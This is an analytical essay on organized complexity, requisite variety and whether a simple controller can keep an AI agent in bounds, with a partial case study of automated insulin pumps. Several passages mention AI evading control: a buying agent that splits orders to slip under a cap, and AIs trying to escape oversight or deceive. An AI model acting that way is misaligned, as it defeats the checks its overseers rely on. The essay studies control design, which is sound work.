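# Organized complexity and whether an AI acting in it can be held by a simple controller

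## What organized complexity is, and what a controller does

Organized complexity is a term for systems of many parts whose behaviour depends on how the parts connect. Living bodies, economies and societies are the usual examples. Too many things vary at once for a few equations to describe such systems, and statistical averages don't describe them either, because the parts do not vary independently. The mathematician Warren Weaver introduced the term in the 1940s.

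AIs now act in systems of organized complexity, and people disagree about what it takes to control an AI there. Some argue that no simple rule can distinguish good effects from bad ones in such a system, so whatever controls the AI must itself be intelligent. Judging that claim requires a fairly exact idea of what organized complexity is and of what a controller does in engineering.

### Weaver's billiard table

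Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, divided scientific problems into three kinds and explained much of the division with a billiard table.

Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict where a single ivory ball on a billiard table will be at each moment. Weaver called this a problem of simplicity because it has so few variables, usually two and at most three or four, that someone can solve it directly. In his account, physical science before 1900 dealt largely with problems of this kind.

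The problem is surprisingly harder with two or three balls, and it becomes unmanageable with ten or fifteen, as in pool. The theory still applies, but for Weaver, following so many variables in detail took too much labour. A computer can now do that work in moments, though small errors in the starting positions still grow with every collision. The fifteen balls are therefore not his example of organized complexity.

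The problem becomes easier again when the table is very large and millions of balls are rolling about and colliding. Nobody can trace one particular ball, but statistical mechanics gives good answers to other questions, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second, or how far a ball travels on average before another strikes it. These answers become more precise as the number of balls rises. Disorganized complexity is this kind of problem, with very many variables that behave erratically one by one but have stable averages. The method works even without a theory of the single event. Life insurance companies stay solvent by the same kind of reasoning, although no insurer can foresee the accidental death of a healthy man.

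Weaver then imagined the balls lined up in a row parallel to one rail, all moving at right angles to the row on exactly parallel paths. They never hit each other, and they touch only two of the four rails. Applying the statistical formulas here would wrongly predict a steady rate of collisions between balls. The balls obey the same laws as before, but their arrangement has lost what Weaver called the "helter-skelter" quality, which made averaging legitimate.

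The row is easy to describe, since the path of one ball gives the paths of all the others. The hard cases lie between the row and the chaos, where the parts depend on one another but don't all do the same thing. Weaver spoke of a great middle region that science had hardly touched. Problems in this region may involve a great many variables, and he warned against reading "middle" as a moderate number. Their distinguishing feature is organization, since their factors are, as he put it, "interrelated into an organic whole".

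Weaver took many of his examples from biology. He asked why an evening primrose opens when it does, how an organism's genetic constitution expresses itself in the adult, and why one substance is a poison when its mirror image, made of the same atoms, is harmless. The last is perhaps the clearest example, because the two substances differ only in how their atoms are arranged. He also asked what the price of wheat depends on and how a government can stabilize a currency. Many variables affect the price of wheat, and they influence each other in ways that are complicated but not random. In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, a Nobel lecture against the economic policy of its day, Hayek (1974) credited Weaver and restated the idea. He said that the character of such a structure depends on how its elements connect with each other, as well as on their properties and how frequently each kind occurs.

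Weaver classified problems, and problems about a single system can be of all three kinds. Bar-Yam (2016), in *From Big Data To Important Information*, gives the example of the Earth, which is as complex as anything we know, though astronomers treat it as a point when they compute its orbit. Similarly, the human body is organized, but we can use averages to estimate how many of a million policyholders will die next year.

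Those averages hold only while the deaths are roughly independent, and an epidemic would make them correlated. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, illustrate this with 100 ladders, each with a one in ten chance of falling. If the ladders stand separately, the chance that all of them fall is one in 10 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero. Tying them together makes each ladder steadier but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. Someone who watched the tied ladders for a while would see less wobbling and might well wrongly conclude that they were safer in every respect.

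### Complexity as a function of scale

"Middle region" is a loose phrase, and it is hard to replace with a single number. A plain count of information ranks a gas as more complex than a human being made of exactly the same molecules, because the gas molecules can be anywhere and so take longer to describe one by one. That ranking seems wrong. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam address this by treating complexity as dependent on the scale of description. At the scale of human perception, a temperature and a pressure describe the gas, while the person still requires a long description.

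The complexity profile is a curve that gives the amount of information in a system at each scale. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a system with N equally likely states takes log2 N bits to describe. Scale is the level of detail of a description, from single parts up to the whole. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) measures scale by counting the parts that act together. If three parts always do the same thing, the information about what they do has scale three. The profile at scale k, written C(k), is the total information that has scale k or larger.

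A hundred fair coins show how this works. For a system that falls into separate blocks, where the coins within a block always agree and the blocks are independent of each other, the formula of Allen and colleagues reduces to a simple sum:

C(k) = the total of H(B) over all blocks B that contain at least k coins,

where H(B) is the information needed to describe block B. For fair coins that is one bit per block, however large the block.

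If the 100 coins are tossed separately, each is its own block, and the profile is 100 bits at scale one and zero above it. The gas and the table with millions of balls have this kind of profile. If all 100 coins are glued into one slab, so that they land the same way up, one bit describes everything. That bit has scale 100, so the profile is one bit at every scale up to 100, as with Weaver's row of parallel balls. If the coins are glued into ten groups of ten, the profile is ten bits at every scale up to ten and zero above it. At scale ten, this arrangement takes more bits to describe than either of the others.

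Real organisms and economies have groups of many sizes, so a mixed arrangement of coins resembles them more closely. If 40 coins are loose, another 40 are glued into four groups of ten, and the remaining 20 are glued into one group, there are 45 blocks. Five of these have at least ten coins, and one of the five has twenty.

| Arrangement of 100 coins | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at each scale from 2 to 10 | Bits at each scale from 11 to 20 | Bits at each scale from 21 to 100 |
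|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loose | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten groups of ten | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed groups | 45 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| One slab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bits in each row add up to 100 over all the scales. Allen and colleagues prove that, in general, this total (the area under the profile) depends only on how much each part can do by itself, and that connecting the parts only moves information from finer scales to larger ones. More large-scale behaviour therefore means less small-scale freedom. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of a factory, which can put all its workers on one assembly line and make many copies of one product, or let them work separately and make a few each of many products.

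A system has organized complexity when its profile has substantial information at intermediate scales, between the single part and the whole. From far away, a person is little more than a position and a velocity. Looking more closely adds the limbs to the description, then the hands and facial expressions, then organs, cells and large molecules. By contrast, the description of a gas gains almost nothing between the temperature and the single molecule. Physicists call such a gap a separation of scales, and it lets them treat the small-scale motion as an average.

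Glued coins are an easy case, and subtler links create two difficulties. For example, three coins might always show an even number of heads. Any two are statistically independent, so checking them in pairs reveals no connection, even though any two determine the third. The 2014 formula also gives minus one bit for this system at scale three, which is hard to interpret. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, proposed another definition, mainly so that the profile would obey a multi-scale version of the law of requisite variety, which concerns how much variety a system needs to cope with its surroundings. Their profile never goes negative, but it depends on how the analyst divides the system into parts. They accept this because they think there is no single correct way to simplify a description.

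The complexity profile is also hard to calculate in practice, because the number of possible dependencies grows very quickly as parts are added. In their 2019 introduction, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam estimate the profiles of armies, health systems and governments by eye. All of these definitions come from Bar-Yam and his collaborators, and the field has no agreed measure of complexity. The profile helps clarify what someone is claiming when they call a system complex, and at which scale, but I would not use it to rank an economy against an organism.

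It also helps with a question that matters for control, whether an organized system can have a short description. Physics offers one encouraging case. When water boils under rising pressure, the difference in density between liquid and steam shrinks, and it vanishes at a certain pressure and temperature called the critical point. A theory built on the average density predicts that the difference shrinks as the 0.5 power of the distance from that point, but experiments give a power of about 0.33. Bar-Yam explains that the theory fails because near the critical point the fluid consists of denser and thinner patches of every size, so the average density doesn't describe any particular place in it. Physicists got the right figure in the 1970s by averaging locally, in steps, and keeping only the few parameters whose influence grows with scale.

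This is an instance of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables and still predicts what matters. Because the water was organized, the overall average could not serve as its short description, but another short description existed. Problems in biology and economics have to be checked case by case to see whether they have one too. Bar-Yam is optimistic, though he concedes that the method is challenging to carry out in particular circumstances.

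### The parts of a control loop

A controller is anything that measures a system, or an agent acting in it, and intervenes to keep it within bounds. A room thermostat has all the essential parts.

The measured variable is the air temperature at the thermometer. The target is the temperature someone has set, say 20 degrees. The action is to switch the heating on or off. Feedback means that the action changes the temperature, which the thermometer then measures again, so each decision affects the next. In the terminology of *ECE 486 Control Systems*, a University of Illinois lecture course, the room would be the plant, the thermometer the sensor, the heater the actuator, and the rule that turns readings into actions the control law.

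Unlike a thermostat, a timer that runs the heating for two hours every morning doesn't measure the temperature it is meant to control. A control textbook from Pearson classes devices like this as open-loop control for that reason. Whoever sets the timer has to know in advance how cold the morning will be and how well the room holds its heat. A thermostat works without this information because it turns the heating on when the temperature drops, whether the cause is an open window or a cold morning. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, lists this robustness to uncertainty as one of the two key properties of feedback. A simple controller follows a short fixed rule on a few measured variables and has no detailed model of the system. Robustness to uncertainty is the main reason to think such a controller might manage something much more complicated than itself.

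Feedback also has drawbacks, according to FBSwiki. It passes sensor errors on to the system, and a badly designed loop can become unstable. Delay is a common reason loops go wrong. Lecture slides from Eindhoven University of Technology give the example of a car's climate control, where the designer has to allow for the time the cabin takes to warm up and cool down.

Some invented round numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the thermostat switches the heating off at 20.5 degrees and on at 19.5, and the room warms or cools by 0.1 degrees a minute. With no delay the temperature moves within a band one degree wide. Now let the thermometer's reading lag ten minutes behind the room. When the reading reaches 20.5 the room is already at 21.5, and when it falls to 19.5 the room is at 18.5. The band is now three degrees wide. In general,

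width of the swing = width of the switching band + (rate of warming + rate of cooling) × delay.

The rule is unchanged, so the lag alone has tripled the swing. A feedback delay is the time between an action and its effect reaching the controller. It is harmless when the system changes slowly relative to the delay, but serious when the system changes fast.

Engineers have somewhat better rules than switching on and off. The most common is the PID controller, which adds three terms to get its output. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term responds to the error accumulated over time, which removes any lasting gap between the measured value and the target. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which gives a crude forecast. A PID controller is still simple in the sense above, because it extrapolates from one measured variable and has no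 model of why that variable changes.

The complexity profile partly explains why a thermostat's job is easy. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) work out the profile of a gas whose molecules move independently apart from sharing a temperature. It has an enormous amount of information at the finest scale but, over a wide range of larger scales, only the information in the temperature. So a thermostat measures nearly everything about the air that matters for its purpose. This stops being true when one thermostat controls two separate rooms, because an average of 20 degrees is compatible with one room at 15 and the other at 25.

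The thermostat has other advantages that are unrelated to scale. Heating always makes the room warmer, so the controller never pushes in the wrong direction. The air also doesn't respond to the thermostat's strategy, as people, firms and many organisms would. Adaptation is a change in behaviour by the people, organisms or programs in a system in response to the controller. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Weaver's categories to AI in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, a conceptual proposal for using AI in companies. They observe that feedback in complex systems often arrives late or distorted, and is often endogenous, meaning that the system itself produces it. They add that a local intervention may change the conditions under which people make later decisions. For example, a government that caps the price of wheat will soon see a lower price, but may learn little from it about whether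 there is enough wheat.

### Controlling an AI that acts in a system

So far the controller has acted on the system itself. An AI agent adds a second loop. The agent observes the system and acts on it, while a controller watches the agent or the system and intervenes on the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, with more than 100 contributors) distinguishes AI agents from earlier generative models because agents can directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

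Suppose a milling company lets an AI agent buy its wheat. The company could cap the size of each order. The measured variable is then the agent's order size, and the action is to refuse an order. The company could instead watch the market and suspend the agent whenever the price moves by more than a set amount in a day. The measured variable then belongs to the system, but the action still falls on the agent. A government with a grain reserve could sell wheat whenever the price rises, whoever caused the rise. In that case the reserve controls the market, and the agent is only one of many sources of disturbance.

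Casper and Mindermann similarly treat the control of deployed AI systems and the resilience of the society around them as separate areas of research. In 2026 they gave resilience its own heading, arguing that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

Controlling the agent is in some ways easier than controlling the wheat market. The milling company only has to limit how much its agent adds to any trouble in the market. It does not have to keep the price of wheat steady, which is one of Weaver's examples of a hard problem. The company can log every order, restrict the accounts the agent may use, and switch the agent off. Nobody has such powers over a wheat market. A controller that can refuse an action also doesn't need to know which action would have been best.

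The task is also harder if the agent adapts to the controller. An agent that learns that the company blocks large orders may split them into small ones. Using copies of the same agent in a thousand mills can also make the task harder. If the copies respond alike to the same news, they resemble the glued coins, because their joint behaviour has a scale of a thousand. A cap on single orders does not measure behaviour at that scale.

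A controller can also do less than the examples so far suggest. Often one part of it, the monitor, watches and raises a flag, and something else, perhaps a person, decides what to do. A simple rule can still take a lot of intelligence to design. The order cap is one number at run time, when the controller operates, but the company may have spent months studying market records at design time, when it worked out and tested the rule.

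The company needs that work to assure it that orders below the cap do little harm. The harm depends on how other buyers respond, how much grain is in store and what farmers decide to sow next year. No log of the agent's orders contains these facts about the wheat market.

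## The argument that the controller must be intelligent

The argument for an intelligent controller starts from the gap between what the milling company can log and how its agent's orders affect the market. Different writers state different parts of the argument, and the full version below is a reconstruction.

1. An AI acts in a system of organized complexity, and its effects run through that system.
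2. Whether an action is harmful depends on those effects.
3. No short rule and no statistical average predicts the effects.
4. A controller has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.
5. So the controller has to predict effects case by case, as an intelligent agent does.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) comes closest to stating the whole argument, but he concludes instead that nobody can fully control a sufficiently advanced AI, whatever the controller is like.

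### Support for the premises

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025), a position paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), states the first premise most clearly. Minai describes the agent and its surroundings as complex systems that keep changing each other. He infers that nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet or predict whether it will behave acceptably there. The agent's values may also shift as it learns, so the results of a test before release may no longer hold a year later.

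The second premise is true of many actions but not all, so the argument applies only to actions whose harm depends on their later effects. An order for wheat may be harmless after a good harvest and damaging in a shortage, and a controller can't tell which from the order alone. But forging an invoice is wrong whatever happens next, and a rule can forbid it.

To support the claim that no short rule is enough, Yampolskiy quotes Werkhoven and colleagues, who argue that people cannot tell a machine what to do in a complex and unpredictable environment because there are too many combinations of situation and action. He also notes that many philosophers doubt that any set of universal rules could capture morality well enough for a morally uneducated person to apply them in every situation. If they are right, a controller that knew all the effects of an action might still lack a rule for deciding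 which were harms.

Failed attempts to manage complex systems offer some further support. A city that builds highways to relieve congestion may attract new drivers until the roads are as full as before. If a park brings in a predator to eat an invasive species, the predator may eat native species too. Large neural networks also consist of many parts that adapt to each other during training, so a constraint on an AI might have unexpected results inside the AI as well as outside it. However, the highway and park examples are hand-picked failures, so they are little evidence of how often simple interventions work.

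The premise that a controller must tell harmful actions from harmless ones is too strong, and none of these writers defends it at length. Suppose the buying agent places 1,000 orders a year, ten of which would do serious harm, and all ten are among the hundred largest. A cap that blocks the hundred largest orders would stop all ten, along with 90 harmless ones. It would work without predicting anything about the market, because the harmful orders happen to be large. If they were spread evenly over all sizes, the same cap would stop about one of them.

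So a controller needs a measurable sign that correlates with harm, and its users have to accept that it will block some harmless actions. Whether such a sign exists depends on both the system and the agent. For example, an agent that splits its large orders into smaller ones removes the correlation between order size and harm.

### The law of requisite variety

The formal support for the argument comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, sees today's research on complex systems as its revival. The central result is W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Ashby explained its implications for complex systems in a 1958 paper, reprinted as Ashby (1991), *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*. Variety means the number of different states something can be in.

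A reservoir might rise overnight by one to eight whole centimetres, depending on the rain. Its gate can either stay shut or drain four centimetres. The owner wants the same level every morning, which would require a different amount of draining for each of the eight rises, but the gate allows only two amounts.

The best rule is to keep the gate shut for rises of one to four centimetres and to open it for rises of five to eight. In the morning the water stands one, two, three or four centimetres above its starting level. No other rule leaves fewer than four possible levels. One of the two gate positions has to serve at least four of the eight rises, and with the gate in the same position, different rises always leave different levels. In general,

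number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of actions.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Eight disturbances are three bits and two actions are one bit, which leaves at least two bits, or four outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica, has a version with one more term:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances, V(R) that of the controller's actions, and K the variety that passive buffering removes. For example, a meadow upstream might soak up some of the rain, so that the reservoir only ever rises by two, four, six or eight centimetres. The buffering is then worth one bit, and the same gate can hold the water to two levels.

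Measurement sets a similar limit. Touchette and Lloyd, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it reduce a system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without that information. If all eight rises are equally likely, a gate that does not respond to the rain leaves three bits of disorder in the morning level. A gauge that reports only whether the rise is above four centimetres supplies one bit, which lets the gate reduce the disorder to two bits.

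All of this depends on what the owner wants. If any level up to four centimetres is acceptable, the eight rises fall into two groups, those that need draining and those that don't. The same gate, with the same one-bit gauge, is then a perfect controller. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam build this point into their statement of the law by counting two states of the environment as one if they don't require different responses. Let Y be the state of the environment, counted in this way, and X the controller's response. They require H(Y|X) = 0, which means that anyone who knew the response could work out the state. Since H(Y) can never exceed H(X) + H(Y|X), it follows that

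H(X) ≥ H(Y).

The variety that the milling company's controller needs depends on how many of the wheat market's states require different treatment of the agent, not on the total number of states, which is enormous. Holding the price of wheat at one exact value might take a separate response to almost every state of the market, but limiting how much one agent adds to a shortage might take very few responses.

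People disagree about how much the law is worth. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology and warns that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good designs. The online notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls it a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. The two views are closer than they sound, because the law is a counting argument that holds wherever its assumptions hold. Applying it therefore means checking those assumptions. For the reservoir, one assumption is that different rises always leave different levels when the gate is in the same position.

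In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Ashby compares his law to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to rule out perpetual motion but then proved very useful to engineers. He hoped his law would likewise push scientists to develop new strategies for complex systems instead of copying those of physics and chemistry.

### Variety at the right scale

A controller can have enough variety overall and still fail because the variety is at the wrong scale. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of two people who have to move a couch but cannot cooperate. Each can lift or not lift, so together they have two separate bits of variety at the scale of one person. Moving the couch requires one bit at the scale of two people, since both must lift at the same moment. Their complexity profile, the amount of information at each scale, is two bits at scale one and zero at scale two, while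 the task requires one bit at both.

Their multi-scale law of requisite variety, which they revised and published in 2025, generalizes this. They divide the controller into parts and pair each part with the portion of the environment it has to respond to. If every part has a distinct response to every state of its own portion, then

C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) at every scale n,

where C_X is the complexity profile of the controller and C_Y that of the environment. School policy is one of their examples. A single national policy cannot suit towns whose needs vary independently of each other. The opposite arrangement fails too, because it would be ineffective for each city to make its own rules for a corporation that operates across the whole country.

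The same reasoning applies to the thousand mills that use copies of one buying agent. A thousand separate caps, however cleverly set, are no use against orders that the copies place together. A switch that suspends all the copies at once supplies one bit at the scale of a thousand mills, and hardly any controller is simpler. In this case the multi-scale law requires coordination, which doesn't have to be intelligent.

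Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient. Comparing profiles can prove that a controller will fail but not that it will succeed, because a controller with plenty of responses may still choose the wrong ones.

### Bar-Yam on hierarchies

A related claim about organizations seems to support the argument more directly. In *Human Civilization II*, a textbook chapter on society as a complex system, Bar-Yam says that the behaviour of a hierarchy as a whole cannot be more complex than the individual who controls it.

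Bar-Yam starts with a muscle, whose contraction is no more complex than the nerve activity that triggers it. An ancient army is similar, because many soldiers follow the same few simple patterns together. Factory workers do different jobs, so a full description of what they all do may be far longer than a description of what any one of them does. Yet if one manager decides what the factory as a whole does, its behaviour at that scale can be no more complex than the manager. Middle managers summarize information on its way up and add detail to orders on their way down, but this stops working once nobody can usefully simplify what the group has to do.

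Bar-Yam's result assumes that one person really determines the collective behaviour, that everyone in the hierarchy has about the same maximum complexity, and that workers don't need to coordinate directly with each other. The limit applies only at the scale of the whole group. He supports his wider thesis, that hierarchies are giving way to networks, with events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the shrinking of large American corporations in the 1980s and early 1990s. These events have many other possible explanations, and he offers them as a reasonable case, not as proof.

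Applied to AI, Bar-Yam's result would mean that if a controller dictated everything an AI did at large scale, the AI's behaviour could be no more complex than the controller's own. People would then lose much of the benefit of a capable AI. But the milling company's cap only blocks some purchases. The agent chooses among the rest, and its choices can be far more complex than the cap. Bar-Yam's limit applies to a controller that directs the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't follow that a controller that only refuses some actions must be as complex as the agent.

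Bar-Yam's remedy for an overwhelmed manager is also to replace central control rather than find a cleverer manager. He expects networks of people who influence each other directly, much as neurons do in a brain, to take its place. *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) later used a multi-scale version of Ashby's law to explain why central control is inadequate for many problems in the military, healthcare and education. No single neuron understands what the whole brain is doing. If the comparison holds, complex behaviour can stay coordinated without any part that is as complex as the whole, so Bar-Yam is an awkward source to cite in support of a single intelligent overseer.

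### Why variety is not intelligence

Ashby pointed out that people taking an intelligence test select the right answer from a set of possible answers, so their measured intelligence can't exceed their capacity to carry information from question to answer. Intelligence therefore requires variety, but a system can have variety without intelligence. A combination lock with six digits, for example, has a million settings, or about 20 bits of variety, and no intelligence.

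The law gives the number of responses a controller needs, but not how to match each situation with the right response. An engineer may have worked out the matches in advance, or people may have found them by trial and error over many years. The controller itself needs intelligence at run time only if it has to work out the right response on the spot, by reasoning about a situation it hasn't encountered before.

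To get from variety to intelligence, the argument must therefore also claim that there are too many situations for anyone to pair each with a response in advance. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a market already give more than a billion possible situations. If each required its own response, nobody could write the table. But if the situations fell into two groups, each with its own response, and one measurable fact showed which group a situation belonged to, a one-line rule would be enough. So the argument rests mainly on the premise that no short rule works. Showing that no short rule predicts the effects of an action doesn't establish this premise, because a short rule might still pick an acceptable response without predicting them.

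### Four conclusions of different strength

"The controller must be intelligent" can mean at least four things, and people often treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

| What the controller needs | What the milling company would use |
|---|---|
| Some model of the system | A fixed cap on orders, chosen after a study of market records |
| Narrow competence | A program that forecasts how far each order will move the price of wheat |
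| General intelligence | An overseer that can also reason about droughts, export bans or riots of a kind it has never met |
| Intelligence equal to the AI's | An overseer that can follow anything the buying agent is able to plan |

The best-known support for the claim that a controller needs a model is a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The proof establishes less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, measured by their entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe them.

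Suppose the reservoir gate sometimes opens and sometimes stays shut for the same overnight rise, leading to two different morning levels. Always choosing whichever level is more common overall would make the levels less varied. An optimal regulator therefore never lets one state of the system lead to two different outcomes. If two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one without loss. It then has a single fixed action for each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

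The rule "shut for one to four, open for five to eight" is a model in this sense, and so is a thermostat's rule. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to contain a picture of how the system works or to make forecasts. It doesn't require good outcomes either, since a regulator that reliably held the reservoir at flood level would produce outcomes that never vary. Conant and Ashby also allow that a sufficiently similar model may develop as people improve a regulator, without anyone intending to build one. The weakest conclusion is therefore well supported, but it excludes very few controllers.

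Delay provides a better argument for narrow competence. Conant and Ashby distinguish a regulator that reacts to errors from one that reacts to their causes, and a cow has both. A centre in its brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in its skin detect cold sooner, so if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first. Error control can never be perfect, because a regulator that kept the error at exactly zero would have no information to act on.

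A small error in a room's temperature is easier to tolerate than a famine that becomes visible a year after the purchases that helped cause it. To prevent such a famine, a controller has to act on causes, and someone has to know which causes lead to which effects. That knowledge may have to be detailed, but it concerns only one kind of system. It can also be built in as a fixed reflex, as in the cow's skin, so even here the controller may not need to forecast anything at run time.

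Yampolskiy makes the main argument about general intelligence. He draws on Ashby's claim that successful control requires a model of what is being controlled, and adds that people cannot model a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI would face nearly unlimited possibilities in the real world, so it would have to be able to create new knowledge of any kind to have enough variety to act safely. Nobody could then limit what it produces without also removing the variety that safety requires.

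The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that nearly every possibility needs its own response, which is the point in dispute. Yampolskiy also deliberately considers the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent, and he asks for complete safety. He grants that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations, and that people can fully verify and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Most systems in use fall between these extremes, and his proof doesn't show what kind of controller they need.

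The conclusion that the controller must match the AI's intelligence is strongest when the AI is trying to escape control. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, think that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. They add that people have one key advantage, because they design the system and can choose its goals. If the AI doesn't want to escape, the case for an equally intelligent controller is much weaker. An agent that buys too much wheat because nobody told it about the shortage causes the milling company a problem without trying to outwit anyone.

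The three stronger conclusions would fail as universal claims if even one fixed rule kept an agent within bounds in a system of organized complexity without forecasting at run time. This would not show that the same rule could hold a more capable agent.

### The regress

The two strongest conclusions lead to an infinite regress. If every intelligent agent acting in a system of organized complexity needs a controller with general intelligence, then the controller needs one too, because it is also an intelligent agent and its interventions affect the same system. For example, a controller that suspends a buying agent at the wrong moment can leave a town without flour. The second controller would then need a third, and so on.

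Gans, quoted by Yampolskiy, observes that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces the same control problem that people face with AI. In Minai's view, the autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning that make an agent useful in an unpredictable world also allow it to deceive and disobey. If a controller had to be generally intelligent, it would need those qualities too and would bring the same risks.

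There are several ways to stop the regress, each with a drawback. The chain could end with an overseer whom people trust without a further controller, either a person or an AI whose goals its designers got right. But that trust would come from something other than control, and the original AI might be able to earn it in the same way. Controllers could instead watch each other in a circle. Wolpert, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proved that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. His proof applies only to a strict sense of control, so two imperfect overseers may still catch many of each other's mistakes.

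The chain could also get simpler as it goes up, with a narrow controller over the capable agent and a fixed rule that people can test exhaustively over that controller. This is probably the most practical arrangement, but adopting it means giving up the claim that a controller must always be as intelligent as what it controls.

The regress undermines the hope that a sufficiently intelligent controller would by itself solve the problem, but it doesn't prove the strong conclusions false. Yampolskiy accepts something close to them and infers that full control is impossible. Minai instead lowers the standard to bounded alignment, which means that the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible. He would expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

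The weaker conclusions largely avoid it. A thermostat has so few states that an engineer can check them all. A program that forecasts wheat prices is harder to check and may fail in a year unlike any in its records, but people can test it against past prices and limit what it is allowed to do.

### Five questions to put to each case

The theorems do not establish how much intelligence a controller needs in any particular system, so that has to be learned from cases. Asking the same five questions about each case makes it possible to compare systems as different as a human body and a stock market.

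1. What does the controller measure? It can only remove as much variation as its measurements and actions allow, and what it measures has to go together with the harm. The size of an order is useful only if large orders are the dangerous ones.

2. How late does the feedback come? A controller that reacts to errors lets some error happen first. The longer the delay, the more harm builds up before the controller responds, and the stronger the case for acting on causes.

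3. Where does the model of the system lie? If people studied the system at design time and left a fixed rule to operate at run time, the case supports only the weakest of the four conclusions. If the controller has to make its own forecasts while it operates, narrow competence is the least it needs.

4. Who adapts? Conant and Ashby assumed that the states of the system occur with constant frequencies, or with frequencies that change slowly enough for the regulator to change with them. People, firms and programs that learn how a controller works can break that assumption quickly, and the controller itself gives them the reason to do so.

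5. What happened? Enough variety, even at every scale, doesn't guarantee that a controller picks the right responses, so the record has to show whether it did. The record also needs a comparison with what would probably have happened without the controller, since a quiet decade may owe nothing to the rule in force at the time.

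## Automated insulin dosing: a simple controller inside a complex body

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood and into the body's cells, so they have to inject it or wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. With too little insulin, glucose stays high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Running out of insulin altogether can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. With too much insulin, glucose drops, and the person may become confused or pass out.

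Some insulin pumps now set many doses automatically. They make a good first case because they act in a living body and researchers have compared them with other treatment in randomized trials.

### Why glucose is hard to regulate

How much and how fast a meal raises glucose depends on what is in it. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so each unit lowers glucose further. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026), a review of dosing without announced meals, adds illness, stress, hormones and sleep as influences. These interact, so the same lunch with the same dose may lead to a normal afternoon or, if the person goes for a run at two o'clock, to a collapse. Using an average dose would not solve the problem, because a dose that suits a large adult might kill a six-year-old.

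Keeping glucose within bounds is still much easier than predicting all of this. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Because the target is wide, many different states of the body need the same response, as with the reservoir whose owner accepts any level up to four centimetres. Often the cause doesn't matter either. A sandwich, a fever and a stressful exam can all raise glucose, and the remedy for each is more insulin.

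### How a pump arrives at a dose

A typical closed-loop pump repeats the same steps about every five minutes.

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose.
2. An algorithm forecasts where glucose is heading, using recent readings, earlier doses and any food the user has reported.
3. The algorithm calculates how much insulin would bring the forecast down to the target.
4. It allows for active insulin, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still working, and limits how much more the pump may add.
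5. If glucose is low, or the forecast says it soon will be, the pump stops delivering insulin.

Two kinds of algorithm are common. The PID controller described earlier gives more insulin when glucose is far above the target, has been high for hours or is rising fast. Model-predictive control uses a few equations for how food and insulin change glucose. It predicts the glucose curve for different doses and picks the dose with the best curve. It repeats the calculation at each reading, so new data correct a wrong forecast within a few minutes.

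Model-predictive control is a borderline case of a simple controller because it makes forecasts at run time, though with a model far simpler than the human body.

Some invented round numbers show how a forecast leads to a dose. Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL and the sensor reads 200. The food still in the stomach will add another 60, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. Without a new dose, glucose would settle at

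200 + 60 − (1 × 50) = 210.

This is 90 above the target, so the right dose is 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8 units. A pump that did not count the active unit would give 2.8 units and bring glucose down to 70.

Now suppose the pump has a fixed limit of 2.5 units of active insulin. One unit is already active, so the pump delivers 1.5 units instead of 1.8, and glucose settles at 135, slightly higher than it would with the full dose. Then the person goes for a run, and each unit starts to lower glucose by 80. With the full 1.8 units, glucose would head for 36, which is an emergency. With 1.5, it would head for 60, which is low, but a glass of juice can correct it. The pump would also stop delivering insulin once it forecast the low, but it can't remove the insulin already under the skin.

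### Two randomized trials

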